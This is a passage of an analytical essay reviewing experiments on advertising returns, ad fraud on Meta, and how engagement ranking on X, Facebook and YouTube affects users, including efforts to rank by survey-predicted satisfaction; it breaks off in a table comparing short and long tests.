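The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that in real experiments, the median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. In the earlier version, only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return, and the most powerful would have needed seven times as many people to do so.

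The usual ways to make the estimate more precise have limits. Adjusting for each customer's past purchases can remove up to half of the variance, but this reduces the standard error by only 29%. Following customers for longer often makes the estimate less precise, because the effect of the ads fades while purchases keep varying as much as before. Spending more per person helps because the same percentage return then corresponds to a bigger change in sales, but the experiment then measures the return on a heavier campaign than the firm may want to run.

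These experiments date from 2007 to 2011, and Lewis and Rao say that the result need not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales a profitable campaign can raise by a large percentage. But large advertisers account for most advertising spending, which in the United States was about $173 billion a year at the time. Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on ads, as one would expect if no firm could tell how much it should spend. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that money follows measurable returns, at least if those returns are the buyer's.

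### Customers who were coming anyway

eBay learned about its own ads by switching some of them off. When someone types "tablet computer ebay" into a search engine, eBay can pay for a link at the top of the results, but an unpaid link to eBay is usually just below. In eBay's experiments, most of the people who would have clicked the paid link used the unpaid one once the ad had gone. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, conclude that ads on searches containing the brand name had no measurable short-term benefit.

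eBay varied its ads by region for searches that didn't include its brand name. Lewis and Rao, describing a 2013 version of the study, report that these ads accounted for 0.44% of sales, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. The central estimate implies a return of −68%, and the top of the interval implies a return of +16%. The experiment covered tens of millions of dollars of advertising and still couldn't rule out a modest profit, but it did show that the returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested.

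Those methods fail because people who see or click an ad differ from people who don't, and even a small difference is enough to distort the result. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings a profit of $30, so the ad pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that gap would be 60 times the effect the ad needs to break even.

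Statisticians can try to adjust for such differences, and Facebook has far more data for this than any advertiser. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether this is sufficient, following an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments. They took 663 large experiments from 2019 and 2020, set aside the control groups, and tried to reproduce the experiments' results by comparing people who had seen each ad with people in the same test group who hadn't. They adjusted for differences using more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would convert. One method, matching, compares people who seemed equally likely to see the ad. The other, double machine learning, also models how likely they were to buy. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which ads raised each kind of activity.

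| Activity | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the effect on purchases almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute this error more to the data than to the models. Facebook auctions each chance to show someone an ad and does not normally keep a full record of what determined the result, so nobody can reconstruct why one person saw the ad and another did not.

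### How misleading is a recorded conversion?

Many advertisers make no such adjustment. They use last-click attribution, which credits an ad with a sale if it was the last ad the customer clicked and the purchase came within a set time, often seven days. On Facebook this measure turns out to be better than its reputation, although it looks like a number that an automated system should not maximise.

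*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) compares last-click counts with 2,226 experimental results from Meta. On average, the counts overstated the extra conversions per dollar by a third. They were too high by a factor of 1.2 for online shops, 1.5 for retailers and 2 for travel companies, so if last-click counts put a travel company's cost per booking at $20, each booking the ads caused actually cost about $40. The rank correlation between the two measures was still 0.89, so campaigns with more recorded conversions per dollar usually caused more extra conversions per dollar. Decisions to keep or drop campaigns based on last-click counts would have differed from those based on the experiments in 12% to 20% of cases.

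Gordon and colleagues think this is because people open Facebook to browse, so someone who clicks an ad there and then buys was probably not already planning to buy. They warn against applying the result to search ads, because people who type a product's name into a search engine often are already planning to buy it.

The correlation also concerns differences between whole campaigns, whereas an ad system mostly chooses between people. Suppose one traveller has a 10% chance of booking a hotel without the ad and a 10.5% chance with it, and another has a 1% chance without it and a 2% chance with it. A system that maximises recorded bookings will show the ad to the first traveller, although it would raise the second traveller's chance of booking by twice as much (1 percentage point rather than 0.5). The system can't detect this mistake from its data, because the traveller it chose does book more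 often. Such mistakes can be common within each campaign even when the correlation across campaigns is high.

Platforms have begun to correct for it. The method in Gordon and colleagues' paper uses campaigns that included an experiment to train a model to predict extra sales from recorded conversions and other routine figures. The model can then estimate extra sales for campaigns that had no control group. Raw last-click counts explained 19% of the variation between campaigns in extra conversions per dollar, while the model explained 88%. Conclusions about campaigns based on the model differed from those based on the experiments in 8% to 12% of cases. Amazon uses a version of the method in its advertising business, and Meta independently developed a similar approach for a product called Incremental Attribution.

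If ad systems are trained to optimize for these estimates, their goal will be much closer to what advertisers want. But the estimates are less accurate outside the training data. The share of variation explained fell to 72% for advertisers with no experiments in the data, and a model trained on 2019 campaigns explained only 60% of the variation in 2020. Optimizing for an estimate may also change the campaigns enough to make it wrong, so a platform would have to keep running new experiments and forgo some ad revenue on each. Advertisers also have to take much of this on trust from the company selling them the ads. Moakler works at Meta, while Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work there part-time and now hold positions at Amazon alongside their university posts.

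### One test, two audiences

Meta offers advertisers two kinds of experiment. A Lift test has a control group that can't see the campaign. Meta runs its auctions the same way for everyone, but if the campaign's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, the system removes it and shows the next best ad. What Meta calls an A/B test compares two ads and has no control group that sees neither.

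A/B tests have a problem known as divergent delivery. Meta randomly assigns people to one of two ads, but this determines only which ad a person may see. The delivery system then targets the people in each group most likely to respond to that group's ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, argue that such a test mixes the effect of an ad's content with the effect of the algorithm's choice of audience.

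*Market Researchers and Online Advertisers, Are A-B Tests Leading You Astray?*, Stone's press release about the study, gives the example of a landscaping company that specialises in native plants and saving water. Suppose one of its ads stresses saving water and the other shows a handsome garden. Whichever ad they see, 3% of keen gardeners and 1% of other people hire the company. If the system shows the garden ad to an audience that is 70% gardeners and the water ad to one that is 30% gardeners, 2.4% of people who see the garden ad will hire the company, compared with 1.6% for the water ad. The company would conclude that the garden ad works 50% better, even though the two ads are equally persuasive.

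Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often the two audiences in an ad experiment differ. Most of them work at Meta, and they could compare audiences on the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user, as well as on traits such as age and sex. The audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of comparisons across 181,890 A/B tests, and in 0.16% of comparisons across 3,204 Lift tests.

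Their defence is that Meta intends this. An advertiser who picks the winning ad will run it through the same delivery system, so the useful question is how the ad and its audience perform together. That is a fair answer for a company that only wants to choose between two ads on Meta, but it doesn't help one that wants to learn what its customers care about or use the winning ad elsewhere. Burtch and colleagues show that giving both ads the same settings, such as budget, audience and placement, can remove the measurable differences, but only three tests in their main sample met the strictest conditions.

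They also acknowledge that an A/B test can't show which ad caused more sales. The garden ad might have done better because it was shown to gardeners who were about to hire the company anyway.

### Ads that convert by deceiving

Better experiments can identify the customers who would have bought anyway, but they don't help against fraud, because a fraudulent ad can have a high incremental return. Almost nobody would have sent money to a fake shop without seeing its ad, so a Lift test would attribute nearly every sale to the ad.

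Fraud also gives an advertiser an advantage in the auction, which depends on the bid and the predicted chance of a response. An honest shop that sells shoes for $40 and spends $30 supplying them can spend up to $10 on advertising per sale. A fake shop that sends nothing can spend almost $40. If 1% of viewers buy from each, showing the ad once is worth 10 cents to the honest shop and nearly 40 cents to the fake one. Burtch and colleagues say the auction also considers users' past feedback and the appropriateness of the content, which should count against fraudulent ads. But the feedback may come late, because buyers may take weeks to realise that the shoes aren't coming.

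Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that, according to internal documents, Meta expected in late 2024 to earn about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports from the same documents that Meta estimated it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for their ads.

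A surcharge makes fraud less profitable and should make some scam ads lose their auctions, but Meta earns extra from those that still win. The 95% threshold for banning advertisers also reflects a judgment about whose losses matter. If banning were the only option, waiting for that much certainty would make sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as letting one fraud continue.

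The $16 billion is an internal projection, and it covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud, so it doesn't measure how much users lost. The reported figures also don't show how much of the problem comes from training models on conversions. Scammers would buy ads under any system that let them, though a system that is good at finding likely buyers can presumably find likely victims too.

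In September 2026, Meta argued in court that its terms of service "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). This argument concerns what Meta owes its users and doesn't settle whether the company could have stopped more of the ads at an acceptable cost. The following month, Rhode Island also sued Meta, accusing it of helping to create scam ads as well as profiting from them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). If suits like these succeed, Meta will bear some of the buyers' losses and will have a financial reason to include them in what its ad system is designed to minimise.

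## What engagement ranking promotes: experiments on X and Facebook

It is much harder to tell whether a feed of ordinary posts has made someone angrier or wasted their evening than to tell how much money they lost to a scam ad. Neither of the feed's harms appears in the platform's financial accounts. Researchers have looked for such harms by comparing feeds ranked by engagement with other feeds, mostly on X (called Twitter until July 2023).

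### How a post gets its score

X's users write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. X chooses among them much as Instagram does, by turning predictions of what each user will do into a score. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement for each tweet, such as whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. In outline, the system multiplies each predicted probability (p) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

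score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, and ignore the other eight predictions. One post clearly explains a new tax rule. The user has a 12% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying, so it scores 0.12 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.255. Another post insults the party the user votes for. The user has a 3% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying to argue, so it scores 0.03 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.57 and ranks first. If asked, the user would say they wanted more posts like the first and none like the second. The tax post would rank first only if a reply counted for less than 6.

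In Epstein and colleagues' data, replies made up 6.8% of all likes, reposts and replies. Even if the rest had all been likes, weighting a reply 27 times as heavily as a like would have given replies about two thirds of the total score. There is a commercial case for a high weight, since a reply takes some effort and gives the person who posted a reason to come back. But a high weight also means that the ranking counts an argument as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

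### A user of two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the same mistake can happen even on a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take them away.

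In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive side. While the reflective side is still interested, it gets an average value of v̄ from each item in the feed. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. For every item the user views, it also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. When the impulsive side finds an item appealing, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one without thinking about whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

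A visit therefore has two phases. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) items, on average, until the reflective side has had enough. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost time and bring nothing. Together,

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit, and chooses to only if it expects a positive net benefit. The table shows three cases, with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

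| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer, and fairly moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 16 |

A platform that moved from the first row to either of the others would see visits grow from 5 items to 14. Moving to the second row would nearly wipe out the user's benefit, while moving to the third would raise it by more than half. If the platform then made the second row's content slightly more moreish, visits would peak at 15 items, where the net benefit is zero, and beyond that point the user would stop coming. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then vanish, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes their account.

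More data on visits doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because swapping p and q changes neither the average number of items seen nor the distribution of visit lengths. Even with a billion users and a perfect A/B test, the platform would know the figure of 14 very precisely but not which row applied. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed for the user would have the same difficulty if it could observe only behaviour.

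Surveys do help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. In the third row, net benefit rises with the length of the visit, while in the second it falls beyond a certain length. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a platform could use a small survey to decide how far to trust engagement and then keep using its behavioural data. It could also track whether fewer people come back, though by then some users have already left.

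In the model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Some moreishness can even be good for users, because moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. If v̄ in the example rises with moreishness, as 3 + 0.8p, the user does best at p = 0.5, with visits of 6 items and a net benefit of 11. But engagement peaks at nearly 19 items, where the net benefit is again zero. Engagement can also be a poor guide when users aren't impulsive. A long series of instructional videos holds a perfectly reflective user for longer than one short video that would have taught them what they needed.

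Users might try to correct the feed themselves by ignoring the posts that tempt them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who do this. Suppose a tempting video holds someone's attention for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. As long as the user opens the tempting kind at least 40% of the time, the algorithm gets no less viewing time by showing it. To change what it shows, the user must open such videos less than 40% of the time, giving up some enjoyment with each one they skip. This is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and Shirali finds that the foresight required can be considerable. A button that lets users signal their dislike with an extra click reduces it substantially.

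All this is theory, and researchers have to ask users to find out whether a real feed is more like the second row or the third.

### Angrier tweets, and what users said about them

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. They also took the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets from both sets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets controls for whom people choose to follow, which many earlier studies of emotion and engagement had not done.

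The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Ranked political tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side. The results were similar when a language model judged the tweets instead of the participants. A separate audit that year by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking favoured emotional posts. Together, these studies are good evidence that the ranking promoted more anger than users' choice of accounts would produce,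 at least for Twitter in 2023.

It is less clear that the ranking failed its users. Across all tweets, people liked the ranked selection slightly better than the chronological one, and they felt a little happier as well as angrier when reading it. The ranking did worse than the chronological selection on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so at least for political tweets, the selection that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred.

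Milli and colleagues also simulated a natural remedy, ranking by what people say they want, by giving each participant the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they had rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the other party stayed roughly the same. So people may prefer their own side on reflection as much as on impulse. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. Neither result shows how such a ranking would work across all of Twitter, because each feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement.

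In the autumn of 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to express values the user ranked lower (a correlation of −0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

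Epstein and colleagues also found that people's likes and reposts matched their stated values quite well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action, while their replies hardly matched them at all (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). They suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the system counts the replies as interest, and it shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and the evidence on engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, part of the problem lies in how the system weights each kind of engagement, and a platform could reduce it by giving likes more weight and replies less, while still ranking entirely by engagement.

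Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a system trained to predict behaviour will mostly learn about quick, emotional reactions. These are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike from one person to the next. Lerman offers a framework but no new data. However, the results for likes and reposts suggest that some quick actions are fairly good evidence of what people value.

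### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

In the largest test of whether feed ranking changes people's politics, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Over about three months, the study detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

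One possible explanation is that the ranking had already had its effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

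Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their political views, and engagement fell only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. They were also more likely to start following conservative accounts. People whose ranking was turned off kept following the accounts they already followed, which may explain why their views didn't move back.

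The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe. An experiment that turns on X's whole algorithm can't show which part of it changed opinions. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, but the feed also showed more posts from activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend partly on what a platform's owner wants. The rightward shift is good evidence that ranking can change opinions, but weak evidence that ranking for *engagement* pushes them in any particular direction.

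Even this experiment found no effect on affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found one by making a much more specific change, to how much hostile political content people saw on X. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which appeared in *Science* the next year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, among them partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed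 for some people and added extra ones for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Dislike of the other party |
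|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Ranking turned off | Fell substantially | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking turned off | Slight fall, possibly chance | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking turned on | Rose | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down | No detectable change | Fell slightly |
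| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts added | No detectable change | Rose slightly |

These results are compatible if hostile posts have a small effect and turning the ranking on or off only moderately changes how many of them people see. During an election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to such posts by 91% among people chosen because their feeds contained politics. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, turning on X's ranking raised the share of political posts only from about 46% to 50%. The experiments provide fair evidence that hostile posts make people dislike their opponents somewhat more for a short time, but they do not support the stronger claim that engagement ranking is a main cause of political polarisation.

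The experiments don't rule it out either. Each changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people, or a small fraction of a platform's users, while everyone else kept writing for the usual ranking. If writers have learned that angry posts travel further, even a chronological feed will be angrier than it would have been without engagement ranking, and comparing it with an engagement-ranked feed will miss that part of the effect.

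### Would a calmer feed cost the platform anything?

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility at limited cost to its business. Their study was far too small to establish this. About 360 people saw fewer hostile posts, and about 360 saw their usual feed. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier, and assuming that the standard deviation of use equals its average, a test of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 21% or more. The gain that Meta celebrated was far smaller, at 0.15%. Adjusting for how much people used X beforehand would let the test detect somewhat smaller changes.

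When hostile posts were moved down, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. When hostile posts were added, both rates were higher than in the control group. Any of these differences could be chance, but in each case the feed with less hostility got less engagement, which would cost a platform money if the effect is real. But hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts in general got more engagement than posts on other subjects, so a platform might lose little by replacing hostile political posts with civil ones, if it had enough civil ones to show.

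A platform could settle the question by running the same experiment on several million people. Some companies have changed their feeds' objectives anyway, partly because of user complaints and lawsuits.

### Whether users would be better off without it

Feeds can affect people's mood and use of time as well as their politics. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, out of 100, when a short survey appeared in their feed. The difference had disappeared by the final survey. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on life satisfaction from having the ranking on or off for seven weeks. These experiments therefore provide reasonably good evidence that some posts upset people as they read them, but little sign that ranking makes adults unhappier in general.

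Lerman attributes much more to engagement ranking, including rising anxiety, depression and eating disorders among teenagers. The proposed mechanism is plausible: pictures of ideal bodies provoke envy, envy holds attention, and the feed supplies more such pictures. But Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media cause these problems. Experiments on American adults who follow politics on X cannot show whether Instagram has these effects on teenagers.

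Other experiments have had people stop using social media altogether instead of changing the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022), in which people induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, an effect that turning off a ranking has not been shown to have. But someone who leaves Facebook also gives up its news, its groups and the habit of checking it, so these results can't be attributed to the ranking.

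These findings are also hard to reconcile with the model of the two-minded user. In that model, the reflective side never visits a platform that it expects to make it worse off, so taking the platform away can't make anyone better off. If people really are happier without it, then either they misjudge how a visit will affect them or the impulsive side decides whether to open the app as well as when to close it. In either case, users' return visits are weaker evidence of their welfare than the model implies.

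Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues study another way usage can be misleading, which is that people may use a product they wish nobody had. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student would demand $40 to leave an app for a month while all their friends stayed on it, but would pay $10 for everyone, including the student, to be without it. The student stays to avoid missing invitations and jokes, not from a lapse of self-control. In the platform's data, the student would look like a loyal user. An economist who valued the app by what people demand to give it up would count a $40 benefit to the student, although the app's existence leaves the student $10 worse off. Even an experiment that paid the student to leave would not measure this loss, because the friends would still be on the app.

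## Changing the target: YouTube, Facebook and the states' settlement with Meta

Platforms have several times changed what their feeds are designed to maximize, and some of the changes reduced usage at first. Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations were designed mainly to get clicks. To explain the problem with this, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a promising title, finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, then tries another video and finds the same thing. Both clicks count as successes, even though the fan hasn't found any highlights. In 2012 the company added watch time to the target, and views immediately fell by 20%.

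YouTube accepted the loss and seems to have gained from it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that more users kept coming back in the long run. The review came out of a one-day workshop with academics and people from seven platforms. It also draws on leaked Facebook documents, so it covers many tests that companies would not normally publish.

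Watch time is a poor proxy too, because it includes hours that viewers regret. When Lex Fridman interviewed Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of YouTube's recommendations, on his podcast, people were watching more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, a total the company had earlier set as a goal. If viewers regretted one hour in twenty, 50 million regretted hours a day would count towards that goal.

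YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Suppose 100 people watch one video for 20 minutes each and 30 of them would give it four or five stars, while 100 people watch another for 12 minutes each and 70 would. The first video has more watch time, 2,000 minutes to 1,200, but the second has more valued watchtime, 840 minutes to 600.

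YouTube sometimes overrides viewer satisfaction too. It demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, for example, on the advice of human raters, even though some people may be delighted with them. In 2019 such demotions cut Americans' viewing of recommended "borderline" videos by 70%, not counting videos from channels they subscribed to. YouTube also says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside this material, so the company gave up less revenue than the lost viewing suggests.

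### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Few viewers fill in surveys, so a platform needs a model to predict how the rest would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works on Facebook. Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matched their interests. It turns each rating into a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict which it will be.

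The small model can learn from a few thousand answers a day because it starts from predictions that the main ranking system already makes about every video and user. Meta adds other facts about the user and the video. These inputs exist for everyone, so the model can estimate how likely people who have never seen the survey are to answer "yes". Meta then adds that estimate to the scoring formula, which gives some videos a modest boost and pushes others down.

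Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches picked by the old rule and 63.2% of those picked by the model. The old rule found 45.4% of the videos that matched viewers' interests, and the model found 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that only about 39% of the videos in the comparison matched the viewer's interests, so always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

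Even weak predictions can improve a feed, because a feed picks a few items out of many. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. With that correlation, if predictions and satisfaction both follow a bell curve, the tenth of items with the highest predictions will on average be 0.35 standard deviations more satisfying than the typical item.

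The answers can skew the model, partly because people who respond differ from people who don't. Suppose heavy and light users are equally numerous, and 80% of heavy users like a video but only 40% of light users do. If 10% of heavy users and 2% of light users answer the survey, 73% of the responses will be favorable, although only 60% of all users like the video. A platform can fix this by giving each light user's answer five times the weight of a heavy user's, but it can't correct for differences it has no record of, such as light users skipping the survey because they are annoyed.

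The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Several participants in the workshop had found that people answer significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, which may be why YouTube once offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different wordings until one gives the result it wants, which Cunningham and colleagues mention as a way to find an innocuous question that justifies demoting controversial content.

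Building the model on predictions of engagement creates a less obvious problem. If two videos have the same predicted engagement and look alike on the added facts, the model gives them the same satisfaction score, even if people would enjoy one and regret the other. The survey also appears right after a video, when a person can judge that video but perhaps not the whole visit. To address users' conflicting preferences, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed asking about whole visits instead.

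In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, tested a survey question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and recommend the question because it predicts next-day return better than clicks, likes or two other survey questions. It may well be a good question, but return visits are a form of engagement, so the researchers are using the survey as a better way to predict engagement.

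Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can set a target: company-wide goals, a team's goals for six to twelve months, the test a new feature must pass before launch, and the terms in the scoring formula. YouTube and Meta have certainly added satisfaction to the formula. Meta reports that every use of its survey model also improved its main measure of retention. In a test on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2% and low survey ratings fell by 6.84%. These results are good for both users and Meta, so they don't show what Meta would do with a model that made people happier but less likely to return.

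### Facebook counts meaningful interactions

Facebook tried another replacement in 2018, when it began to favour posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reactions. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The new target was still a count of recorded actions, and Facebook had to decide how much weight to give each one. It planned to count each emoji reaction, including "love" and "angry", as five likes. Before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether this would favour controversial posts.

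For example, suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 30 likes and 4 "love" reactions, and a post about a local crime gets 5 likes and 12 "angry" ones. If everything counts equally, the photograph scores 34 and the crime post 17. Under the planned weights, which give one point for a like and five for a "love" or "angry" reaction, the photograph scores 50 and the crime post 65.

Later documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues give the employee's worry some support. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scale. A 2020 analysis found that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it was among the 1% or 2% that reached the most people. People at the workshop said that engagement and quality conflicted most strongly for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares. These findings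 don't isolate the effect of the 2018 weights, since Facebook had ranked by engagement before. But in 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, which suggests that it had come to see those two signals as harmful for political content.

The benefits of the 2018 change were small. Facebook kept some users on the old ranking for comparison and found that the new one raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six months. If the two groups were the same size, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny. The survey could still have missed a larger effect on a few people.

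### What a longer test finds

Companies usually test a feature for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. Some also keep a control group on an old version of the product for months or years, and the two kinds of test can give different results.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes trashy or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
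| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook sends people only a few notifications | Fewer visits | More use after a year |

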